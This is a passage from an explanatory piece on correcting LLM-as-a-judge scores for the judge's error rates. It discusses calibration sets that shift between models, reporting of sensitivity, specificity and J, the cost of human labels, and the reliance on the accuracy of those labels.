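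Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older formula is that it stays valid when the models under test get better or worse, as long as the judge misgrades the same share of correct answers, and the same share of wrong answers, in the test set as in the calibration set. This matters because people often label a calibration set once and keep it for years.

### Error rates that shift between models

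That condition is the weak point of the error-rate correction when evaluators compare models. If someone measured the judge's error rates on model A and used them for model B, the formula would give B a score of (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 64%. B would appear four points ahead of A when it is really 1.5 points behind, which is a larger error than the raw scores give.

Evaluators have good reasons to expect such shifts. A judge with self-preference may accept more wrong answers from its own family of models, and one biased toward Markdown may overrate any model that uses it. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Lee and colleagues suggest the error rates could depend on features such as length as well as on correctness, but the evaluator then has to know which features matter and have enough labels to measure their effects.

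*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one calibration set between models unless the evaluator can justify it. It recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals. J summarizes the other two and is normally their sum minus 1, so it would be 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. A clear difference in J between models is a reason not to share the set. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

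The same paper recommends that evaluators state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many answers people labelled, and which sources of uncertainty the error bars include. For example, an interval that accounts only for the choice of test questions leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Collecting a separate calibration set for each model brings back much of the human labeling that judges were meant to avoid. At 200 labels per model, a leaderboard of 30 models needs 6,000 human labels, and every new model adds another 200. These labels may be unnecessary when the gap between two models is large, since a plausible difference in the judge's error rates is unlikely to reverse a 30-point lead. Human labels are most useful for the few models at the top, but close comparisons also require the most labels.

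The corrected score is only as accurate as the human labels it relies on. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and they treat the resulting label as the truth. This is reasonable for an arithmetic problem whose answer someone can check. In their Arena test, however, they treated the voters' choices as the truth, so the correction brought the judge's win rates closer to those votes, including any preference the voters had for long answers.
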